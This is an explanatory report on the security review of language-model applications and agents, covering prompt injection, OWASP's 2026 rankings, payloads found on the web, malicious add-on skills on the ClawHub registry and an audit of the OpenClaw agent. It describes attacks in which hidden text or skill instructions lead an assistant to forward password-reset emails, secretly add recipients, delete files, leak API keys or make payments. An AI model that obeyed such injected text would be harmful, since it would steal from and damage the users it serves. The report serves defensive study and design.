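# Contextual Security Review of Language-Model Applications: Prompt Injection and Architecture Flaws

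## What a security review of an LLM application looks for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or an assistant that summarises email, is software that sends text to an LLM and uses its output. Many of these applications give the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as reading a mailbox, running a command or fetching a web page. Engineers call an application an agent when the model chooses the actions and carries them out through tools.

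A security review of an LLM application looks for ways an outsider could make it do harm. Much of the work is the same as for any software, since LLM applications also have login pages, databases and outdated libraries. The rest is needed because any text that reaches the model can change what it does next. An attacker who can send it text therefore gains some influence over whatever the application lets the model do. How much damage this can cause depends largely on the design of the rest of the application.

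### One email assistant, step by step

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about their email. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the application places before every conversation. The prompt states that the assistant helps one employee with one mailbox. The application also supplies descriptions of two tools, one that searches and reads messages and one that sends them.

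An employee asks an LLM application what a supplier wrote about the March invoice. The application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the question into one text and passes it to the model. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it returns structured text that names the search tool and a search term. Ordinary program code recognises this as a tool call, runs the search with the employee's permissions and finds the supplier's message. The application then adds the body of that message to the original text and sends it all back to the model. The model writes an answer, which the employee reads.

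Now suppose the message contains an extra paragraph, in white type on a white background, that directs any assistant reading it to collect recent password-reset emails and send them to an outside address. The application appends this paragraph with the rest of the message, and the model may then return a call to the send tool. The call is well formed and names a tool the assistant has, so the program code runs it as it would any call the employee wanted.

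The fault arises because the model receives the system prompt, user request and retrieved text as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains. There is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Applications do put markers around each part, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a document's contents. That training makes the model less likely to act on the white paragraph but can't guarantee that it won't, because the preference is a learned tendency that no part of the program enforces.

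Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. Forcepoint, a security company, credits the programmer Simon Willison with coining the term in 2022. The injection is direct if the user types it, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt. It is indirect if it sits in content the model reads, like the white paragraph in the supplier's message. Indirect injection worries reviewers more because the user is the victim and the attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to get text into it. For the email assistant, an employee's address is enough. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may succeed without any direct input from the user.

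### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar flaw, SQL injection, since the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program might look up a customer by pasting the name a visitor typed, unchecked, between quotation marks in an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as part of the command.

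The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so it treats the visitor's text as a name whatever characters it contains. Using parameterised queries for every value removes the flaw, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code.

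Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, itself a security vendor, that the text a model receives has no equivalent of the parameterised query, so every mitigation makes an attack less likely but cannot rule it out. SQL's grammar separates values from keywords, so software can tell them apart, but English grammar doesn't separate instructions from data. "Please forward this to Anna" might be an order to the assistant, a request to the employee or a line from an old thread. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on who wrote it and whether that person has any authority over the assistant, which its syntax doesn't show. A developer also cannot have the model ignore every request it finds in an email, because employees will sometimes want the assistant to do what a colleague's message asks.

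Practitioners took some time to accept this. Steve Wilson founded the list of LLM risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. When the list first appeared, Wilson told ReversingLabs, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care, but that assumption has proved false. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London trade conference in June 2026.

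### Four established review methods

Signature scanning means searching files or text for patterns already known to be malicious or vulnerable. The pattern may be the fingerprint of a known virus, the version number of a faulty library, or a stock phrase used to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. The method is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time. An email assistant could run such a scan on each incoming message, but an attacker could evade it by rewording the phrase, and a newsletter article about prompt injection could trigger a false alarm. The scan would also miss that the assistant has a send tool it may not need, because a function that sends email doesn't match any list of malicious code.

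Static analysis examines source code without running it. The analyser parses the code and applies rules to it, for instance that no web address should serve private data without a login check. It can reach branches of the program that testers seldom exercise. But its rules describe mistakes that many programs share, so they will not cover a permission check that one company invented for its own product. In an LLM application, the analyser also treats the system prompt as an ordinary string, and it cannot examine how the model chooses between answering a question and sending a message, because that choice is not made in source code.

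Taint analysis traces untrusted data from where it enters a program, the source, to where it could do harm, the sink. The analyser marks the body of an incoming email as tainted, and every value that the program computes from it inherits the mark. If a marked value reaches the send function without passing a check, the analyser reports the path. In conventional code this path can be followed through assignments and function calls, but in the email assistant it runs through the model, and no code records which input words shaped which output words. The safe assumption is that everything the model returns after reading a tainted message is tainted too. This makes every tool call after the first email suspect, so a reviewer needs further rules to decide which calls to allow.

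Threat modelling starts from the design, often before any code exists. A threat model is a structured description of a system's assets, trust boundaries, possible attackers and routes of attack. The email assistant's assets are the mailbox and the ability to write in the employee's name. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The assistant has one where a stranger's message enters the model's input and another where the model's output becomes a tool call. Possible attackers include anyone who can send the employee an email.

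Practitioners have reduced this exercise to a few rules of thumb for agents. Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Help Net Security describes, is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A single injected prompt can make an agent with all three exfiltrate private data, meaning send it somewhere the attacker can read. Meta's rule lets an agent have two of these properties without human approval, but requires a person in the loop if it has all three, as the email assistant does. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a security testing firm, works through OWASP's advice for almost the same case. A tool that summarises email needs to read messages with the requesting user's permissions, but it doesn't need to send them. Removing the send tool blocks the obvious route for exfiltration, but others may remain. If the program that displays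 the model's answer automatically loads links or images in it, those requests can also carry data out, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP now lists this channel.

### Contextual security analysis

Contextual security analysis means judging a component's risk by what it is for, what it can reach, where its data comes from and how the system around it is built. For example, a function that sends email is harmless in a program that mails out a weekly newsletter, but in an assistant that reads strangers' messages alongside private ones, an attacker can use the same function to steal data.

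The term comes with a product attached. James Wickett, co-founder and chief executive of DryRun Security, a company that sells automated code review, set it out in a talk to developers, Wickett (2023), in *Context Over Mandate Where Developers and Security Meet*. There it means using all the context available while developers write code to make assertions about the security of a change. Wickett sorts that context into five factors under the acronym SLIDE:

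| Factor | Meaning in Wickett's talk | If a developer adds a send tool to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The shape of the application | Which outsiders can get text to the model, and by what route |
| Language | The programming language and framework | Known weaknesses of the library that passes tool calls |
| Intent | The person making the change | Who added the tool, and what for |
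| Detection | The output of other security tools | Any scanner warnings about the same files |
| Environment | The application's purpose in the organisation | Whether the mailboxes belong to interns or to the legal department |

SLIDE was made for any kind of code change, and the examples in the talk come from an ordinary web application. The slides defined intent by the person making the change, but in a later interview with Pandagle (2025), *Why Application Security Needs Context at Code Review, Not More Alerts*, Wickett explained it mainly as why a change matters. In the interview's example, a conventional rule-based analyser flags a raw database call, while a contextual one is supposed to notice that a new web address skips an authorisation check that exists only in that company's code. Wickett said that DryRun's agents more than double the accuracy of older static analysers, but this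 is a vendor's claim based on comparisons that DryRun ran itself.

This report uses "contextual security analysis" more broadly than DryRun does. Here it covers reviews of whole applications and their add-ons as well as single code changes, and it includes tracing a failure back to the design decisions that allowed it. It doesn't require any vendor's software, so a person can do it with a diagram of the email assistant and a list of its permissions.

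A reviewer can establish before launch whether the email assistant can reach one mailbox or all of them, even without knowing which message will manipulate it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity-management vendor, pointed out in a ReversingLabs article that what a manipulated model may do is a permissions question, and that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Some practitioners doubt that reviewing an agent in advance can achieve much. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued in the same article that conventional software is a fixed artefact that someone can inspect and approve, while an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. Maccherone would focus on noticing failures quickly and adapting the system so that they do not recur. This is a fair objection to any review that tries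 to predict what the model will write, but it has much less force against a review of permissions.

### Why OWASP ranks prompt injection first

OWASP released the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August. Prompt injection ranks first, as it has in every edition since the list began in 2023, and sensitive information disclosure ranks second. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third.

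Earlier editions of the ranking relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, votes counted for 75% and data on real incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. About 14% of the records lacked enough detail, leaving 6,639. Wilson described the exercise in OWASP (2026), the project's own announcement, as a test of community expertise against real-world incidents.

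The expert vote and the incident data disagreed sharply on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten by incident count alone. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and data agree, would score about 2 and take first place. So the method must have used something other than bare ranks, perhaps vote totals or broad tiers, and expert opinion kept prompt injection on top. Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, rose from ninth place to seventh.

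OWASP calls its explanation a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be true, but the count by itself cannot establish it. The number of recorded injections is roughly a product:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that reach a public database × share that the classifier labels as injection

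Good defences lower the success rate of attacks, which reduces the number of recorded incidents. A shortage of attackers, poor reporting or an awkward labelling scheme would also reduce that number. To isolate the effect of defences, OWASP would need to know how many attempts they stopped, which an incident database does not record.

The evidence on success rates only partly supports the explanation. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance can hardly explain the low count, which would have to be the result of the controls around them.

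Differences in reporting are a plausible alternative explanation. Vulnerability databases exist mainly to record flaws in widely used products. A company whose in-house assistant leaked a few emails has little reason to file an entry. It may never learn of the leak, because an agent can follow an injected instruction without any sign of a problem.

Labelling could matter just as much. When an injected paragraph makes an assistant send out private mail, the event is a prompt injection, a disclosure of sensitive information and a case of excessive agency. If the classifier filed each record under its most visible result, the count would miss the injection that caused it. Another OWASP report, on the security of agents, suggests that this happens. Help Net Security, covering it in June 2026, identified prompt injection as the technique common to most of the incidents, and OWASP maps it to six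 of the ten categories in its separate list for agentic applications. That mapping is a judgement, not a count of incidents, so it cannot correct the August figures. But the two records are probably counting different things, since the same technique is nearly absent from one and common in the other. Differences in defences may also explain part of the gap, because agents are newer than chatbots and their defences are probably less mature.

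OWASP's main advice is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone manipulates the model. That advice still holds whether injections are rare because defences work or common but unrecorded.

### Injections found on the public web

The number of attempts is the only term in the product that outsiders can partly observe, because some indirect injections sit on public web pages. Google and Forcepoint published searches of the web for them within days of each other in April 2026. Google's search was far larger. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports. The researchers focused on static sites such as blogs and forums and left social media for a separate study.

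Google began with a signature scan for known injection patterns. The scan returned an overwhelming number of false positives, a common weakness of this method, and many of them were research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection. The team therefore used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter the matches, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining matches included pranks, search-engine optimisation, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attempts. Only a small number tried to extract data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as reporting no significant amount of advanced attacks and concluding that attackers had not yet used published research at scale.

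Forcepoint searched for individual attacks, and Sewani described ten of them in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. A payload is the text that carries the attacker's instructions. Some are closer to mischief than crime. One makes a false copyright claim to stop an AI system from answering questions about a page, and another has the system credit the content to a named consultant and recommend that person's services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes others that are plainly hostile, including one meant to make a coding assistant delete files and directories, one meant to obtain a secret API key (a credential that lets one program use another), and one with complete directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Sewani argued that the payment instructions are detailed enough to indicate a working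 attack rather than a probe. The same article quotes Sewani as saying that impact "scales with AI privilege": a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low-risk target, while an agent that can send email or make payments is a high-impact one.

A month earlier, Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had also reported active abuse. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, its researchers documented 22 techniques for building such payloads and what they believe is the first observed case of an injection getting past an AI ad-review system. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such attacks, which is no reason to doubt that the pages exist. But without the total number of pages searched, the examples don't show how common such pages are.

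Google's scan is the better evidence on frequency, and it suggests that serious attempts were few on the open web in early 2026. It probably undercounts them, because a search for known patterns misses attacks written in new words. Forcepoint's telemetry has the same problem, since it also triggered on stock phrases. Finding a payload on a page also doesn't show that an agent ever read it and acted on it. The larger gap is that a crawl of public pages does not reach mailboxes, shared documents or company chat. Someone who wanted to attack the email assistant could send it an email without publishing anything.

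## Scanning agent add-ons: the ClawHub registry

An attacker can also reach an agent through an add-on that its owner installs. Many agents now accept add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder of files that an agent uses to do one kind of task, such as filing expenses or controlling a television. Every skill contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose. Some also include scripts, reference documents or configuration files.

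At first the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. When a request seems to match one, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md into the model's input and follows it. Any script in the skill runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions. People share skills through public registries, so the author is usually a stranger. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. OpenClaw's own code has also had flaws.

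### Attacks written in prose

Malware in most software packages has to be code, but a malicious skill can use plain-language instructions because an agent will act on the text in its SKILL.md file. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, catalogued 632 vulnerabilities in skills they had confirmed as malicious, and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages and not mention it.

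The white paragraph in the supplier's email was out of place because emails aren't supposed to give the assistant orders, whereas skills are. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) argues that defences that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data therefore don't carry over to skills. A malicious command in a skill sits among many legitimate ones and has the same authority.

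Attackers can also use a skill's documentation to deceive the user. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube utilities and similar tools. Their documentation looked professional, but a "prerequisites" section told the user to install another program first. For Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open. Mac users were told to paste in a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill's folder contained instructions for getting the malware, but not the malware itself. By mid-February Koi's count had reached 824 in a registry of more than 10,700 skills. Koi sells protection against malicious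 add-ons, but it named the individual skills, so others could check its findings.

### How ClawHub scans a skill

ClawHub now runs three scanners on every new version of a skill and passes their results to a language model, which gives a verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes what each part does.

The registry's own static analysis applies rules to the text and code in the folder to detect dangerous commands, access to stored credentials, secrets left in files, code assembled at run time and downloads from untrusted sources. It can detect a command that deletes files, but it cannot determine whether the user wants them deleted.

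VirusTotal is a service that checks files against about seventy antivirus engines and web addresses against lists of bad ones. ClawHub bundles the skill into one file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. If VirusTotal has no analysis on record for that hash, ClawHub uploads the bundle for a fresh scan. Koc and colleagues call this evidence signature- and reputation-oriented, but OpenClaw said when it announced the partnership that VirusTotal would also run Code Insight, a tool based on Google's Gemini model. Code Insight starts from SKILL.md and looks for instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour. OpenClaw also conceded in the announcement that a harmful instruction in natural language won't trigger a virus signature.

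NVIDIA's SkillSpector focuses more than the other scanners on what a skill tells an agent to do. According to the *SkillSpector* documentation, it first searches all of a skill's files for 64 patterns, including hidden instructions, excessive permissions and known malware. An optional second stage uses a language model to assess context and intent, which NVIDIA claims raises precision to about 87%. SkillSpector does not run the skill.

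The final step is ClawScan, an OpenAI Codex agent. It receives the three results along with the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history, and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means a user should review the skill before trusting it. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's findings as advisory, so they cannot block a skill by themselves.

### One invented skill, scanned three ways

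Suppose a developer publishes a skill called receipt-sorter, described as renaming the receipts in one folder and adding up the totals. The script does exactly that and never connects to the internet. But SKILL.md also instructs the agent to search the user's whole mailbox and home directory for anything resembling a receipt, and to delete the originals after filing them, without asking. The developer may have meant this as a convenience, but an agent that followed these instructions would read private mail and might destroy documents the user hadn't asked it to touch.

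Static analysis would probably pass the skill. ClawHub's rules cover destructive delete commands and stock injection phrases, but this instruction is a polite English sentence that would probably match neither. VirusTotal would most likely pass it too. Its antivirus engines would find no malware or malicious web address, and Code Insight might flag the deletions or might summarise the skill as a file organiser.

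SkillSpector has patterns that fit the problem. If it reported access beyond the stated function (5 points), capabilities beyond the stated purpose (10) and high-impact decisions without a person involved (25), the total would be 40. NVIDIA's scoring multiplies the total by 1.3 when a skill contains executable scripts, which gives 52. A score of up to 50 gets a "caution", and anything higher gets "do not install". The script's presence would therefore change the recommendation from "caution" to "do not install", even though the script is the one harmless part of the skill.

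ClawScan would then have two clean results and one advisory. It would probably return "suspicious", but might return "clean" if the description openly mentioned the mailbox search and the agent asked before deleting anything. Koc and colleagues give real examples of both verdicts. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer by reusing a login session. SkillSpector scored it 100, but its documentation discloses what it does, and ClawScan judged it clean. Another skill, a remote control for Roku televisions written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got a "suspicious" verdict because it could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, which its documentation did not properly disclose.

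### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of ClawHub on 31 May 2026 that contained the latest public version of each of 67,453 skills. They counted a scanner's result as positive if it rated the skill suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector returned positive results for 32,856 skills, or 48.7% of the registry, compared with 5,225 for VirusTotal and 4,434 for static analysis.

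They had expected the results to overlap heavily. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but for 81.9% of those only one did. All three flagged just 468, or 0.69% of the registry. For each pair of scanners, the study measures agreement by dividing the number of skills that both flag by the number that at least one of them flags:

overlap = both positive ÷ (first positive + second positive − both positive)

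This measure, the Jaccard index, would be 100% if two scanners flagged exactly the same skills. No pair scores above 10.4%. But two scanners that flag very different numbers of skills cannot score near 100%, even if the longer list includes every skill on the shorter one. The last column below gives the highest possible score for each pair, calculated from the study's totals.

| Pair of scanners | Both flag | At least one flags | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
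|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% | 84.9% |

The overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector is thus fairly close to the maximum possible. SkillSpector flags 79% of the skills that static analysis flags, but because it flags half the registry, some of that overlap is due to chance. The 81.9% figure also largely reflects how often SkillSpector issues advisories, since it accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills with a single positive result.

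VirusTotal and static analysis are better evidence of real disagreement because they flag similar numbers of skills and both examine the bundled files. They have only 586 flagged skills in common, while two unrelated scanners with the same totals would share about 343 by chance. No pair of scanners in the study has a Cohen's kappa above 0.082, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

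*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), a study by researchers with no stake in ClawHub, also found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. Low agreement is therefore probably common among skill scanners, whatever its cause at ClawHub.

### Which scanner matches which verdict

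ClawScan judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The scanners' results look very different across the three groups:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal positive | Static analysis positive | SkillSpector positive | None positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

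SkillSpector is the only scanner with a positive result for 56.3% of the suspicious skills, as it would be for receipt-sorter. VirusTotal dominates among the malicious skills. Koc and colleagues conclude that antivirus engines examine bundled code, where malware is found, while SkillSpector examines instructions and declared capabilities, where excessive authority shows up.

This probably explains much of the pattern, but the 6.8% is harder to explain. SkillSpector flags almost a third of clean skills, so a skill with a malicious verdict was about five times less likely to get an advisory than a clean one. If SkillSpector merely overlooked malware, it should flag both groups at similar rates. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it also scans every file and checks for malware signatures. Missing results may partly explain the low rate, because the study counts a missing or failed scan as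 non-positive. SkillSpector has no resolved result for 1,247 skills, enough to include all 192 malicious ones without an advisory.

VirusTotal's 72.8% partly reflects how much weight ClawScan gives VirusTotal's result, which it receives before deciding. ClawScan judged fifty skills malicious although no scanner was positive, which Koc and colleagues attribute to provenance, metadata and moderation history. Some malicious verdicts are also policy decisions. For example, ClawScan gave one to a browser automation skill that openly advertises ways around bot detection, although the person installing it may not be the victim.

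Individual SkillSpector categories are weaker evidence about a skill than their names suggest. The most common one, permissions wider than the task needs, appears on 4,593 clean skills and 5,047 suspicious ones. Data exfiltration findings appear on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. The study notes that these findings are more common among clean skills, but that is true only of the counts, 1,196 against 996, because there are many more clean skills. The difference in rates is small because many legitimate skills send data somewhere, such as an email summariser that posts to a channel the user picked.

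### Verdicts without a human check

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and smaller OpenAI models produced the rest. Koc and colleagues call these verdicts silver labels, automated judgements that are useful but not ground truth, and warn that a different model could move the line between clean and suspicious. People have confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the first release leaves those labels out, so nobody can calculate any scanner's recall or precision from this dataset. The 75.3% and 72.8% are rates of agreement with ClawScan, which had already received the scanners' results.

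SkillSpector's use of a language model adds to the problem. When SkillSpector and ClawScan both flag a skill, two models may be reacting to the same wording in the same way. The authors acknowledge this circularity and give it as a reason to study disagreement rather than agreement.

The six authors, two from the OpenClaw Foundation and four from NVIDIA, write that the low overlap does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners. The data can't support that claim, because overlap would be low whether the scanners examined different risks or made many unrelated mistakes. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the scanners on skills whose true status is known.

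Etteib and colleagues report a small test of this kind, using 65 skills that human reviewers had classified as malicious and 13 they had classified as benign. SkillSpector caught 13 of the malicious skills, a recall of 20%, with one false alarm. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10, with no false alarms. The sample came from skills that the researchers' own detectors had flagged, so these rates may not hold for malicious skills in general. The researchers group SkillSpector with keyword scanners, which suggests its model stage may have been switched off. Even so, a clean SkillSpector result looks like weak evidence that a skill is safe.

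The paper's own detector, Locate-and-Judge, scored much better on that sample, as expected given how the sample was chosen. A small language model processes the whole skill, and the program ranks passages by how much attention they receive, which is the weight the model gives each piece of text as it computes its output. A stronger model then judges only the top five passages. The researchers scanned 134,934 skills this way for about $34. Of 82 confirmed malicious skills that posed as ordinary tools, the method found 68, while the same strong model found 37 when given the full text. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation make the malicious text harder to detect. If so, a model-based reviewer such as ClawScan could miss a malicious sentence even when the sentence is in its input.

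### Watching what skills do

The study by Liu and colleagues gets closer to ground truth because it ran suspect skills. In January 2026, the team collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which is ClawHub. Pattern matching, with a language model to analyze the prose, narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The team ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys and recorded its network traffic and file access. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 candidates, such as a fake key leaving the container. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

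Most of the other 605 were legitimate, often penetration-testing tools or password managers. A password manager has to read passwords, so a pattern match, or even odd behaviour, does not prove that a skill is malicious. The reviewers therefore compared what each skill did with what its documentation said. Among the confirmed malicious skills, 73.2% had capabilities that nobody could have inferred from their public descriptions.

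Observation also misses some malware, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and some malware waits longer or stays quiet when it detects a container. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the run. A dormant trigger doesn't prove malice, but because of these triggers they treat their count of 157 as a lower bound.

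*MalSkills* (2026) reports an even larger search of seven registries. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and manual review confirmed 400. Of those, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries, including ClawHub, that already scan their skills.

| Source | Skills examined | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | Vendor's audit | 341 | 11.9% |
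| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Mostly a language model's verdict | 206 | 0.31% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Observed behaviour and two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues, ClawHub only | 30,228 | Two reviewers | 48 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | Manual review | 400 | 0.27% |

Koi's share is far higher than the rest, probably because of its timing. ClawHavoc was then flooding ClawHub, which was small and had much weaker defences. The May snapshot covers skills that were still public after months of blocking and removals. The shares in the lower rows are also minimum estimates, since reviewers only checked what a detector had already flagged.

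These counts reflect the number of uploads more than the number of attackers. One publisher, impersonating 85 brands, accounts for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them use the fake-prerequisite trick. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand from an old copy of ClawHub, counts a skill again whenever someone republishes it under a new name. A scanner tuned to one large campaign could therefore score well on collections like these and still miss an unfamiliar attack.

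At the other end, ClawScan calls 37.8% of ClawHub suspicious, which is far too much to review by hand. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether more context would shrink such a list. They took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill from another registry, and had a language model compare each skill with the documentation and code in the rest of its GitHub repository. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. The method would not work on ClawHub, whose skills come without a repository, and an attacker could fool it by building a convincing project around a malicious skill. Still, the result suggests that most alerts on those other registries were false alarms.

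Examining context also revealed a risk that scanning a skill's files could not. Some registries link to skills on GitHub instead of storing them, and Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that linked to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the old account names and served new files to anyone installing those skills. This takeover is much harder on ClawHub because it stores its own copies.

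## Reading an agent's source code: the audit of OpenClaw

A skill scanner examines an add-on, but not whether the agent will load it safely. The agent is also a large program with its own flaws. In June 2026, OpenClaw's repository contained 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Between the end of January and the middle of May, its maintainers had published 602 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws. Some flaws defeat a safeguard that seems sound when considered alone. For example, a permission check can't block a skill's set-up script if the agent runs the script before the check.

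In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited OpenClaw's "runtime", their term for the code that builds the prompt, interprets the model's reply, runs tools, loads skills, writes to memory and checks permissions. All of this code runs with the privileges of the person who started the agent, so no internal barrier contains a mistake in one component. Their tool, ClawAudit, is a set of static-analysis rules written for this kind of code.

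### From a data-flow diagram to five classes of flaw

The researchers first drew a diagram of how data moves through OpenClaw. It shows three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside services. At each boundary, the researchers asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation that data could affect, and which component stood between the two.

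They then applied STRIDE, a threat-modelling checklist published by Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no reliable log can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team dropped repudiation because it concerns logging, and most denial of service because it appears only when a program runs. They kept denial-of-service cases where the code visibly lacks a size limit.

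Tampering became two classes. An attacker can alter the text that goes into a prompt or the values that go into a command, and a check that protects one does nothing for the other. This gave five classes of flaw:

| STRIDE threat | Class of flaw | Example | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | A folder's name carries instructions into the system prompt | 3 | 4 |
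| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | A value from the model changes a shell command | 5 | 3 |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A file tool follows a link out of its permitted folder | 14 | 12 |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | An error message contains a secret key | 13 | 7 |
| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | A function acts on a request without checking who sent it | 9 | 4 |

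Semgrep and CodeQL are widely used static analysers. Semgrep compares code with templates, while CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. Three extra Semgrep rules, for scripts injected into web pages, bring the total to 47.

The researchers took the classes from STRIDE but based the rules on past flaws. They read the vulnerable code behind 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and encoded the patterns that recurred. A typical rule flags a risky operation that has no protective operation around it. One prompt-handling rule, for instance, reports any system prompt that includes the path of the user's working folder, unless the surrounding code calls a function that cleans the text. Without that cleaning, someone who can choose a folder's name can insert text into the system prompt.

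### The test on 217 later advisories

To test the rules, the team built a benchmark called OpenClawBench from the 446 advisories whose fixes they could trace and whose code the analysers could read. They had used the 229 older advisories to write the rules. The other 217 appeared on or after 1 April. The team collected these only after the rules were final and ran the test on them once.

| Rules | Found among the 229 older advisories | Found among the 217 later ones |
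|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard security queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the ones they came from, so they were not just fitted to particular bugs. However, both sets of advisories come from the same project and share many naming habits. Zhang and colleagues expect the rules to work on other agents but did not test them on any.

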